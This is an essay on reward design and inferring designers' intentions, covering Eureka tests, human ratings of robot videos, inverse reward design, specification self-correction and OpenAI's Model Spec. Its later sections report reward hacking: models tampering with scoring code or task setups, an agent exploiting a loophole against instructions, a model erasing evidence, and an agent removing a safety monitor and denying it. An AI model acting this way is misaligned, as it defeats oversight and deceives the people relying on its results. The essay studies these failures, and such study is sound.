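Revising rewards using feedback from training seems to help mainly when the first attempts don't solve the task. When Eureka could try only 16 rewards per task, whether the model wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, including putting a peg in a hole, writing them all at once worked worst.

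The researchers then added a few simple choices to RDA, an existing method that works without the benchmark's score. In RDA, a model that can interpret images rates how well the robot completed the task from frames of a video. The researchers tested two versions. The one that ranked rewards by these ratings came second overall, and the one that ranked them by the benchmark's own measure came first. This is promising for designers who have no ready-made score, provided that a video shows what they care about.

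### Whether the task looks done

Two of the researchers checked this by rating 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
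|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (mostly simple moving figures) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool touched the right spot. Better cameras or contact measurements would help. In HumanoidBench, the benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking, and correcting that requires a different reward. The HumanoidBench correlation is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.47, and it covers only two tasks.

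The raters agreed with each other more about completion (0.83) than about naturalness (0.54), although these figures come from only 24 and 17 clips. Individual raters were also less consistent about naturalness. When they unknowingly saw a clip again, they gave the same completion score 84 percent of the time and the same naturalness score 62 percent of the time. Most of the changes were small, but they suggest that a designer may not have a precise standard for how a robot should move.

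In some cases, the reward itself was clearly flawed because it was high for behaviour that nobody would call walking. Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench clips earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The scripted figure from the introduction that hopped backwards earned about as much, as did one that rocked in place.

The researchers picked the clips to cover a range of scores, so the nine don't show how common the problem is. Unnatural success was less common across all the tasks they rated for both completion and naturalness. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had very low naturalness ratings.

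### What the task description leaves out

A more serious example is the robot from the introduction that scratched a patient's itch with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Assistax already had a separate reward for what patients prefer, and the robot scored poorly on it, but the search wasn't using that reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that task descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it. A designer who asks for a robot that scratches an itch doesn't add that it mustn't crush the person's arm, because anyone would take that for granted. She would object as soon as she heard that the robot pressed that hard. But she may have no view on whether the robot should approach from the left or the right, and might form one only after watching it move.

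A language model could fill in the obvious parts of a reward, since it has learned from a great deal of text about pain and injury. But the search can still discard rewards that reflect this knowledge. Suppose the model writes one reward that limits the robot's force and leads to a score of 70, and another that has no limit and leads to 80. A system that keeps only the highest-scoring reward will discard the one that made the robot gentle. The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

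One remedy is to include more in the description about how the task should be done. DrEureka, a later version of Eureka, adds a safety instruction to keep motion stable and smooth. This remedy works only for requirements that somebody has thought of.

Another option is to let a model judge the behaviour, but the judge in this study was least accurate on high-scoring robots, where accuracy mattered most to the search. Its completion ratings for these robots differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips.

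### A language model as a prior over intentions

Inverse reward design needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. In the grid worlds, the prior contained no knowledge of people, so the robot treated lava and gold as equally likely. A language model could supply that knowledge.

In the earlier example with unfamiliar terrain worth −10, 0 or +10, a robot that maximised its average score crossed the terrain instead of taking the detour. Suppose the robot's camera shows glowing molten rock, and a language model assigns the three values probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent. The average score for crossing falls from −2 to −11.7, below the detour's −6, so the robot takes the detour without any worst-case planning. If the camera showed gold instead and the model assigned a high probability to +10, the robot would cross and collect it. A good prior could therefore reduce both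 the danger and the original method's excessive caution.

The same calculation shows that if a language model is confidently wrong about the terrain, the inference will not correct the error, because the terrain never appeared in training.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a robot needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A language model might also supply these. People often write about their own and each other's mistakes, so a model trained on that writing could learn many of the assumptions. But they would be assumptions about people in general, and a particular designer may be unusual.

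A broad prior can also hide the fact that a designer hasn't made up her mind. In the garden with artificial turf, a language model might be 90 percent sure that most people don't mind a robot crossing the turf. That would be a reasonable prediction of the designer's answer, but the robot would then probably cross without asking her, even if she had never considered the question.

### Correcting a flawed specification

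In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) tested whether language models can recognise the intention behind faulty written instructions. The models did creative writing and coding tasks under specifications or scoring guides that contained a flaw, which let them score highly without doing what the user wanted. They exploited the flaw in 50 to 70 percent of cases.

Gallego then had each model criticise its own answer, rewrite the specification to remove the loophole, and answer again under the new version. This reduced exploitation by more than 90 percent, which would bring a rate of 60 percent below 6. The procedure doesn't retrain the model, so the model must already have been able to work out what the user probably meant but hadn't used that ability in its first answer.

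The order of the steps probably matters, because the model's guess about the user's intention has become the written instruction by the time the model writes its final answer. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model choosing its guess over the text it is given. A designer could use language models in a similar way to review a reward before training, when adding a missing limit on force takes only a line of code.

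This result has limits. A loophole that gives bad work a high score is easier to recognise than an omission that reasonable users would disagree about. A model that can rewrite its own instructions may also remove a rule the user intended, so the user should see the new version before the model follows it.

### Knowing the intention without acting on it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives stronger evidence that understanding a user isn't enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task setup. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. METR attributed the behaviour to the models' apparent misalignment with users' goals rather than to a failure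 to understand users.

In later tests by METR, models didn't need to infer the intention because the instructions stated it. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it got its result. These are individual incidents, so they don't show how often models behave this way, but a better prior over intentions wouldn't have prevented them.

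A coding agent can know what its user wants and still not act on it. Suppose the agent can either try to repair a program, which passes the tests 60 percent of the time, or change the scoring code, which always passes. It is 99 percent sure that the user wants a working program and sees a 1 percent chance that she wants only a pass. If the agent maximises its test score, it changes the scoring code no matter how sure it is of what she wants. If it maximises its estimate of the chance that she gets what she wants, the repair is worth 0.6 and the tampering 0.01, so it tries the repair.

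In inverse reward design, the robot plans with its posterior over the true reward, so its inferences about what the designer wants guide its behaviour. Nothing guarantees this link in a language model. Training can teach the model to predict what people want and also to do whatever raises its score, which can conflict with what people want.

Asking a model what the user would want therefore tests only its understanding. A designer relying on the model also needs to check what it does when a shortcut scores higher than the intended behaviour.

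### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

At least one large developer has adopted a view of instructions close to that of inverse reward design. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. On this view, an instruction is strong evidence of what someone wants but not a complete definition of it, and models should use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

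The Spec also limits what a model may do with its conclusions about what a user wants. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that literal obedience fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, but also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can point out that the user may regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

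The mathematics of inverse reward design leaves open whether a robot should ask a designer whose answer it can predict. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain has no reason to. Under the Spec, even an accurate prediction doesn't replace the designer's decision, which matters most when she hasn't yet formed a preference.

In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who previously asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake (reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026). Placing the order without comment would ignore her earlier request, while refusing outright would give it too much weight. The model should ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

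The Spec also tells the model to keep what a user said separate from what it inferred about her. Otherwise, the model could treat a guess from one conversation as fact in the next and count its own inference as new evidence.

Another rule covers side effects like the broken vase. According to 日本時事新聞, the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than her request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. A user therefore doesn't have to list everything the model mustn't damage, but the model still has to foresee the side effect and recognise that the norm applies.

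The lava cake is a fairly easy case because the user has expressed both wishes herself. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A harder case would involve a user who has never mentioned the matter and would find constant questions annoying.

A written rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before publishing the new version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach its models the values in the Spec.
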